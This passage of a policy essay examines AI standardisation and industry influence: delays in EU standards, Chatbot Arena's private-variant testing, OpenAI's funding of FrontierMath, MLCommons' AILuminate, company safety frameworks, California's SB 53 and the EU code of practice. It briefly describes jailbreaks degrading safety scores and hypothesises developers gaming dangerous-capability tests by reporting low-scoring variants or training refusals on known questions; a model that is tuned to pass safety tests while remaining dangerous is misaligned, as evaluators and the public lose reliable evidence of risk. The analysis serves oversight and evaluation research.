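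Delay could weaken the Commission's veto further, because companies may have to wait even longer for guidance if it rejects a text now. The Commission's original deadline for the standards was April 2025, and they were still in development when it answered the Ombudsman's inquiry. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to make them available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the usual final vote. The following month the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late.

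The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that JTC 21's new calendar also strictly limits the time for resolving comments. People in participating countries can comment during the public enquiry without joining a national standards body, which should bring in some new views. But Mueller and Yoo warn that short deadlines can shut out groups without the staff to respond quickly. Specialists who already work on standards full-time will find the deadlines much easier to meet.

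### Whether formal bodies should standardize frontier tests

The delays at JTC 21 support a broader argument that formal standards bodies are the wrong place to write tests for the most advanced AI. International standards typically take 18 to 36 months to develop, according to Roberts and Ziosi. If a committee had started developing a test like The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, at the beginning of 2026, a model would have completed it within months, long before the standard was ready.

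Roberts and Ziosi propose that formal bodies standardize "trailing-edge" matters on which experts largely agree, such as how a company should manage risks. Faster organisations would write the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" matters, including new tests. For this role they suggest government AI institutes and industry groups such as MLCommons, which already publishes safety benchmarks. For example, a formal standard might require a company to test for a certain danger, and the current specification would provide the tasks and scoring rules.

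Their main example is fairness in language models, and they do not claim that it represents every problem in AI. Tests for dangerous abilities raise fewer disagreements about values than fairness tests do, but they become outdated at least as quickly. Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) likewise warned in *Repurposing the Wheel* that standards tied to a particular AI design may not be useful for long.

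Early computer networks are a well-known case of standardizing too soon. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization, with the support of many governments, designed a complete set of network standards before anyone had tested them widely. Mueller and Yoo recount that the design proved too complex and did not match what users wanted. The Internet Engineering Task Force approved protocols only after engineers had working versions, and its protocols became the ones most networks used.

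The comparison has a weakness, because engineers can see whether two computers connect, but a safety test can appear to work for years while missing a rare hazard. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to make their networks compatible. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies have less reason to write strict rules about harm to other people unless they face pressure from outside the industry.

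Waiting for experts to agree may leave the public exposed to the danger in the meantime. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung want to prepare by bringing safety researchers into standards bodies, or by creating a new body that can start and update standards very quickly. A commenter on their proposal, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, replied that standards rarely influence the leading companies and mostly spread good practice from them to everyone else. On that view, even an excellent formal standard would do more to improve the safety of weaker developers than to restrain the strongest ones.

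Moving frontier tests to faster organisations may also give the large developers more influence. Roberts and Ziosi were told that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies are largely absent from formal standards work and prefer these faster organisations, which cooperate more closely with them. Such organisations need not limit interest groups as ANSI does, hold a public enquiry or allow appeals. If a formal standard referred to the latest test published by one of them, that organisation would control the tasks, the pass mark and the revisions.

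A formal body could keep some of that control without writing the tests itself. It could set rules on who may test, what access testers must have and how they report results. It could also require any organisation that writes the tests to publish its members, its funding and its reasons for each revision. These rules would not have to change each time a new model solved the latest test.

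## How large developers gained an edge on shared AI tests: Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath

Academic researchers started Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote, in 2023. The research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. No standards committee wrote either one, but many people came to rely on both to compare the leading models. In both cases, a few large developers had advantages that most competitors lacked.

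### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types in a question, gets answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site calls each contest a battle.

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sport, because simply counting wins would be unfair to models that had faced strong opponents. The method gives each AI model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). A model with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times in four. The site finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The method can rank two models that have never met, as long as a chain of common opponents links them.

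Visitors ask new questions every day, so a developer cannot simply train its model on an answer key. This helped make the site what *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls the de facto standard for comparing such models. The researchers examined about two million battles and 243 models, and concluded that the site's practices favoured a handful of large companies. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

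### Publishing the best of several results

Chatbot Arena let developers enter unreleased models under invented names, see how they scored, and decide which one to release. Scores for the others stayed private. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten from Google between January and March, but none from academic labs.

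Choosing the best result raises a developer's score even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose a developer has several variants, each with a true score of 1200. Votes are noisy, so each test is equally likely to give 1190 or 1210.

- With one variant, the expected published score is 1200.
- With two, the developer has to publish 1190 only if both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected score is 1205.
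- With five, all the tests come out low only once in 32 times, and the expected score is about 1209.

Suppose a competitor has a slightly better model, with a true score of 1205, and tests it once. It gets 1195 or 1215. The worse model comes out ahead 25% of the time if the first developer also tests only one variant, and 48% of the time if the first developer tests five.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

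LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only its best result benefits from that noise.

The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent results: about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. LMArena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, or fewer than two extra wins per hundred battles between otherwise equal models.

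LMArena also argued that the advantage disappears as new users vote on the released model. The invented example supports this, although the developer with five variants starts about 9 points too high. If the same number of people vote again and the site averages the old and new results, the expected error falls below 5 points, and it keeps shrinking as more people vote.

However, new votes remove only the part of the advantage that comes from luck. Variants also differ in ways that voters notice, and a developer that tests 27 of them has a good chance of finding one that suits this audience. According to The Decoder, the operators said that if private testing helps models to "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

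Tuning a model to please Chatbot Arena's voters is good only if other users have similar preferences and get the same model. With Llama 4, the public got a different model. Meta had entered an experimental version that it had customised to please human voters, and the leaderboard's operators said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version that the public could download to the leaderboard.

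### Unequal data and retired models

Developers can also learn from the questions that visitors ask. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every question sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. LMArena complained that the study understated the share of open models, which LMArena put at 40.9%. Much of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count 41 fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. The two groups together received 38.6%.

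Developers get more data by entering more variants and by appearing in more battles, and the site shows some models far more often than others. Individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in as many as 34% of battles in a single day, while no model from the small developer Reka exceeded 3.3%. The operators say they show the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. That is sensible, but it also gives companies that are already ahead more data to train on.

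To find out how much Chatbot Arena data might help a model, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy with a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, and on MMLU, a general test of knowledge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
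| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on the data made the models much better at the kind of question asked on Chatbot Arena but didn't improve their results on the general test. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have noticed the improvement. ArenaHard results usually track Chatbot Arena rankings closely, so developers use them to predict how a model will rank. But nobody outside the companies knows how much of this data they used in training.

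The operators also decide when to retire a model. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the official list of retired models had only 47 entries. About 88% of open models had been retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

Retiring one model can change the ranking of the rest, because visitors' questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If a model that was weak in English but strong in Russian were retired before such a shift, its early losses would still count against it, and in favor of the models that beat it, with no later wins to offset them. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues retired one halfway through such a shift, and all four changed places. They invented the win rates, so the simulation shows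 that the problem can occur but not how much it distorted the real leaderboard.

### The rules that Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This is a good answer to the charge that it secretly favoured the biggest companies. But a university lab that can afford to train only one variant gains little from an equal right to enter 27.

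Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The site, now called simply Arena, has done neither. Its current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026 and make smaller changes:

- If Arena tested a model privately, it marks the public score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version.
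- It keeps a public list of retired models.
- A developer that wants a score shortly before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical.

The first rule deals with lucky scores and the third with cases like Llama 4. Developers can still test many variants, withdraw the ones that do badly and keep the results private. Arena also gives them the conversations from these tests to help improve their models. Its rules allow up to 80% of battles to include an unreleased model, so visitors who think they are helping to rank public products may spend much of their time testing unreleased ones.

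Large developers clearly benefited, but nobody has produced evidence that they pressed for the rules that helped them, so none of this establishes capture. Singh and colleagues suggest that some of the problems built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to certain large companies.

### Who knew that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath

For FrontierMath, mathematicians wrote original problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI kept almost all of the problems unpublished so that developers could not train models on the answers. Contributors signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email.

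On 20 December 2024 OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper on the benchmark thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people seem to have realized until January that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. That month, a contractor who had worked on the project complained in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had not known about the funding.

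Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied under the post that this had been a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them all. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors, without naming OpenAI, that an AI company was paying.

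The economist Paul Romer thought the set of 50 was a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he pointed out that OpenAI would still see the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them, while its competitors could not see them at all. He also predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent test of o3.

### Whether access raised OpenAI's scores

*OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. There are several possible innocent explanations for the gap between this score and the 25% OpenAI claimed. The released model was not necessarily the one OpenAI had tested in December. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have given its model more computing time or better supporting software, and that OpenAI used an earlier set of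 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

A better test is to compare scores on problems that OpenAI could study with scores on problems that it could not. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should do worse on the second group. Epoch AI has published such figures for two models. Tier 4, an additional set of exceptionally hard problems, has 48 unpublished problems. Epoch withholds 20 of them from OpenAI, including the questions, so Romer's objection does not apply to those 20.

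| Model and problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch withheld the solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found "no evidence of over-fitting" based on the first row. The last row shows the opposite pattern, but Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant.

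The withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier. Epoch could check this by giving the same two groups of problems to a competitor's model, which has seen neither. If that model showed a larger gap in favour of the withheld problems than OpenAI's model did, OpenAI's access might have helped.

This comparison would also miss an advantage that several commenters on the forum post raised. A company that has a hard test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep the training methods that work best, without ever training on the problems. The resulting model might also do better on unseen problems, so the two groups would show no difference. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3.

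Whether or not access improved OpenAI's models, it gave the company control over the announcement. OpenAI could run the test itself and publish a striking result on launch day, which no competitor could do. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said in January that he believed the 25% figure, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. By the time Epoch published one, OpenAI's figure had been circulating for four months.

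OpenAI's ownership has not kept its models in first place. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts, scoring 87% and 88%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### What Epoch AI did differently afterwards

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on its FrontierMath pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also states that xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, under terms that let Epoch publish the result whatever it was. Readers can use these disclosures to decide how far to discount a score, but OpenAI still owns the problems it commissioned.

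A newer benchmark avoids the ownership problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so there was no answer key for a funder to buy. A computer program checks the proofs, and anyone can read the problems and the code.

Its scoring rules also deal with the selection effect seen in Chatbot Arena. Each model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems under these rules, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra many further attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more. Epoch published those results separately and left the official score at two out of 68. A developer running the test privately could have reported all five solutions without disclosing the failed attempts.

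This approach works less well for safety tests. Mathematicians can publish an unsolved problem without harming anyone, but a public list of unsolved steps in making a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. Evaluators therefore have to keep some safety tests secret, and somebody has to decide which developers may see them.

### Developers' money in safety benchmarks

Chatbot Arena and FrontierMath measure how capable or how popular a model is, so developers want high scores. On a test for dangerous abilities they would usually want low scores, so they would have reason to publish the lowest-scoring variant instead of the highest. The developer with five equally good variants would then publish an expected score of about 1191 instead of 1209. A company that had seen the questions could also train its model to refuse those questions, while leaving it just as dangerous when a user asked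 something slightly different. Neither the Chatbot Arena case nor the FrontierMath case contains evidence that any developer has done either of these things.

The best-known industry safety benchmark is AILuminate, from the engineering consortium MLCommons. It gives a chatbot more than 24,000 prompts across twelve hazard categories and grades the answers, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). MLCommons' *AI Safety* states that Google, Intel, Meta, NVIDIA and Qualcomm funded the initial working group. The group's participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, universities, the RAND Corporation and the non-profit SaferAI. Companies whose models would be tested therefore helped fund and write the benchmark, through a process that *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) describes as open.

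The grades now have some influence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read annual survey, reports that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" under normal use. Every model did worse when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

A developer would naturally prefer a standard based on the first kind of test. MLCommons has nonetheless published a draft benchmark of the second kind, which measures how far a model's safety falls under attack. That counts against the simplest suspicion about industry money, that funders captured AILuminate. It doesn't settle whether they influenced the choice of hazards or the pass marks, which would require comparing early drafts with the final text.

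## How company safety frameworks became a reference for law

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and what actions it takes. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California and the European Union have since built legal duties around them.

### From three companies to an industry format

METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of company safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024.

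Under these frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous capability, the company has to add safeguards before releasing the model or, in some cases, before continuing development. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic itself chose this threshold and judged whether a model had reached it.

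At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) presented the three existing frameworks as more detailed versions of what the sixteen had promised. Four more companies signed later, and twelve had published frameworks by the time METR released the 2025 version. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

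### How the Frontier Model Forum described common practice

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It collects its members' practices and publishes them as guidance. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts at these companies. Much of the advice, such as testing a model with several wordings of the same question, would suit any evaluator.

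The brief also advised evaluators to consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what search engines and other tools already make possible. This seems reasonable because stopping a chatbot from sharing information found in any encyclopedia protects nobody, but the result depends heavily on the baseline.

Suppose a company may release a model if it raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by less than 10% compared with the tools people already have. Eight companies release models one after another, and each model raises the risk by 9%. Every model passes, yet together they almost double the risk. If the companies had all measured from the original level, the second model would have failed, because two increases of 9% compound to about 19%.

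The Forum acknowledges this problem, which it calls "risk creep", in Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It also warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while less careful competitors carry on. Its members had chosen different compromises:

- Meta, Microsoft and Amazon compared a new model with what was already available.
- Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment, but could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.
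- OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similar system without comparable protection. It first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it had to tell the public.

The Forum concluded that harmonized practices would help. A common baseline could stop companies from using one another's releases as an excuse to relax their standards. It could also let all of them relax their standards together, depending on who sets the baseline and when it changes.

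The same report found an emerging consensus on three kinds of danger: CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act autonomously against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. It also described two kinds of threshold. The first is the capability level at which a model could enable extreme harm. The second is the level of safety the model must then reach before the company releases it or trains it further.

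Three months later, the Forum tried to bring this work into a formal standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published an outline of a standard for testing AI, and the Frontier Model Forum (2025) submitted comments asking for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose systems, based on its own reports and similar practices. It wanted the guidance to cover marginal risk and recommended sending the draft to the international committee for AI standards. This could turn practices that six companies had described into an American draft and then a global standard. The comments do not show how NIST responded.

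The Forum did have something to offer. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five company frameworks with international risk management standards. The international standards were systematic and well tested in other industries, but they were not designed for frontier AI. The companies had specific thresholds and triggers for testing, but often did not explain why they chose those thresholds.

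### What California kept, added and dropped

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, relied less on the companies' own policies. It would have created a state board to issue guidance and set auditing standards, required developers to hire outside auditors, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

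Its successor became law in September 2025. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains a finding that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million must now publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and "industry-consensus best practices".

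The law doesn't specify where any threshold should lie. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that developers only have to describe whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The name of the required document also moved closer to industry usage, from "safety and security protocol" in earlier versions of the bill to "frontier AI framework", the Forum's term, in the final law. This doesn't show that the Forum asked for the change.

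The law also adopted the concept of marginal risk from the company frameworks. It excludes the risk from information that a model provides if people can find it in substantially similar form elsewhere, but the other source cannot be a foundation model, the broad kind of AI model that the law covers. A developer therefore cannot excuse its model's answers by arguing that a competitor's model provides similar information, which several of the company baselines would have allowed.

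Legislators also gave the frameworks some legal force. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and must publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to it. The law also requires reports of critical safety incidents and protects employees who raise concerns, regardless of what a company's framework says.

However, legislators had dropped several stronger provisions along the way:

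- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers;
- a maximum fine of $10 million;
- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that developers use internally, which now go to a state agency as confidential summaries.

According to the committee's analysis, the authors narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and other business groups said they would oppose the bill unless it changed. Anthropic supported it. Not every change weakened the law. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a bill that covered risks of more than 100 deaths, while the final law covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

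The pattern fits corrosive capture better than an attempt to keep out newcomers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which spared smaller companies the full requirements. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. Illinois also required the yearly independent audits that California had dropped.

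### Who took part in drafting the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice, separate from the formal standards that JTC 21 is writing, explains how they can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Thirteen experts appointed by the European Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could give feedback, according to Euronews (2025). The Commission published *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, later approved it, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

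Developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that developers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations had to rely on working groups and crowded plenary meetings, where they submitted questions through an app and could not unmute themselves. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft. Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes of the developers' workshops, despite a promise to share them.

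Complaints continued almost until publication. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (June 2025) objected that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access late in the process. Campaigners also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. One of the consultants, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft promote its Copilot assistant to French companies. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties could compromise the consultants but did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

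Before the workshops started, the European Commission justified them by pointing out that developers were the code's main addressees under the Act (*First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024). Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed the developers. According to Hersey (2025) in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, called the process "exemplary", although he was discussing a letter from the US government rather than the complaint about access.

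The Commission's reason justifies meeting the developers separately, since they know what a requirement would involve in practice, but not withholding the minutes from everyone else. Google was right about the number of participants, but a campaigner who can only vote for questions in an app has much less influence than a company that can discuss a clause with its drafter.

The developers also had leverage because nobody could make them sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative told the investigators that the code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures. Google eventually signed, and said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version came closer than the initial one to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals. Brando Benifei,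 a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said developers had "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

### Two risks that most frameworks leave out

Both sets of rules repeat the dangers that companies had chosen to test for. The first row of the table counts entries in METR's 2025 survey. It counts Cohere's entry on malware under cyberattacks and entries on automated AI research under loss of control.

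| Text | CBRN weapons | Cyber-attacks | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve company frameworks | 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Frontier Model Forum's consensus | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU code, compulsory list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only Cohere's and NVIDIA's safety frameworks listed unlawful discrimination as a risk. The second draft of the EU code still required every developer of a powerful model to assess the risk of large-scale, illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft then sent EU member states lobbying papers that asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional. The third draft, in March 2025, made it optional. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objected that the AI Act itself names harmful bias and discrimination as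 examples of risk. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament wrote that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law.

According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters explained that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products with it should answer for human rights violations. A bank that uses a model to assess loan applications knows more about those loans than the developer does, but the developer is better placed to find a bias in the model itself, which all its customers would inherit.

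The final code was a compromise. It kept discrimination off the compulsory list but requires developers to draw up their own list of other risks that could be systemic, using a broad set of factors. Each developer therefore has considerable freedom to decide whether to include discrimination.

This is the strongest evidence of capture in the EU case. The text changed, companies gained from the change, and documents show that two of them asked for it. But there is no evidence that these documents persuaded the drafters, who had their own reason for the change. Showing that the public was worse off would also require comparing models tested under both versions.

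Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered manipulation in their frameworks, yet the final EU code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks. A developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) uses the code's vocabulary and lists the same four risks, so here the regulators seem to have influenced a company rather than the other way around. SB 53 leaves manipulation out, so a developer that ignores this risk may comply with California's law but not the EU code.

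The code is also stricter than many frameworks about thresholds. It requires companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Microsoft, by contrast, preferred qualitative thresholds because they were more flexible.

### What the frameworks promise and how they change

California's requirement to comply with a framework is only as demanding as the framework itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on each criterion would have scored 54%.

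| Area | Median score | Best existing commitments combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Phrases such as "may consider" also left companies free to decide later whether to pause development. A law that enforces companies' promises can discourage them from making specific ones, because a company that promises only to consider a pause is unlikely to break its promise.

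The scores are partly a matter of judgement. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and based their criteria on a risk management proposal that three of them had helped write. They assessed what companies had committed to on paper, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score higher than a cautious one with a vague framework.

Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' accounts left out 30% of material changes, and 64% were either left out or mentioned without making clear what had changed or in which direction. Weakened commitments were more likely to go unexplained than strengthened ones (70% against 52%).

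These figures need some caution because an AI model did most of the initial coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of the entries, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it weakened one part of a commitment and strengthened another. But Zhu's revisions to the initial codes mostly moved changes out of the completely undisclosed group, which lowered the 30% figure.

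Since version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic has published marked-up copies that show every change to the text. Neither California nor the EU requires this. California's SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU code requires them to send each update to the Commission's AI Office. A company could meet California's requirement with a general explanation that doesn't mention a deleted promise. Zhu recommends also requiring a list of every changed commitment.

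Developers report their test results in separate documents, often called model reports or system cards. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three from spring 2025 with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies had advised on the checklist. Reed and colleagues counted how many of the applicable criteria each report met at least partly for its best-documented test:

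- OpenAI's o3: 11 of 20
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4: 11 of 23
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5 of 19

There were seven criteria that none of the reports met, even partly. For example, none gave a sample question or specified what result would have disproved its conclusion. All three came out before STREAM, so the companies had not ignored an existing standard. But Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

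The Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, shows why these details matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, later gave both models its recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so there is no reason to suspect that OpenAI chose the easier version to hide anything. SB 53 requires large developers to publish only summaries of their assessments and results, which might well leave out the difference between the two versions.

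### Expertise or a head start

One interpretation is that developers wrote the first safety frameworks because they had the knowledge, and lawmakers sensibly used what existed. Another is that these frameworks set the agenda, so everyone else could only argue about changes to them.

The companies' expertise explains much of why their frameworks became a reference for law. In 2023 few outsiders had tested such models closely, and *Trust but Verify* gives that expertise as the reason SB 53 lets companies design their own practices. The companies did not invent the whole list of dangers, though. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recall in *International AI Safety Report* that governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 stressed risks from misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. The summit's declaration also recognised effects on human rights, fairness and privacy, but those concerns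 largely disappeared from the frameworks and from SB 53.

One way to separate the two readings is to look at decisions lawmakers could make without the developers' knowledge. Only someone who understands both biology and AI can say what a model must be able to do before it would help a novice make a weapon. Deciding whether discrimination should be on a compulsory list takes much less technical knowledge. The frameworks' weakness on governance supports the same reading. Companies could have copied internal audits from other industries, yet seven of the twelve scored zero on them.

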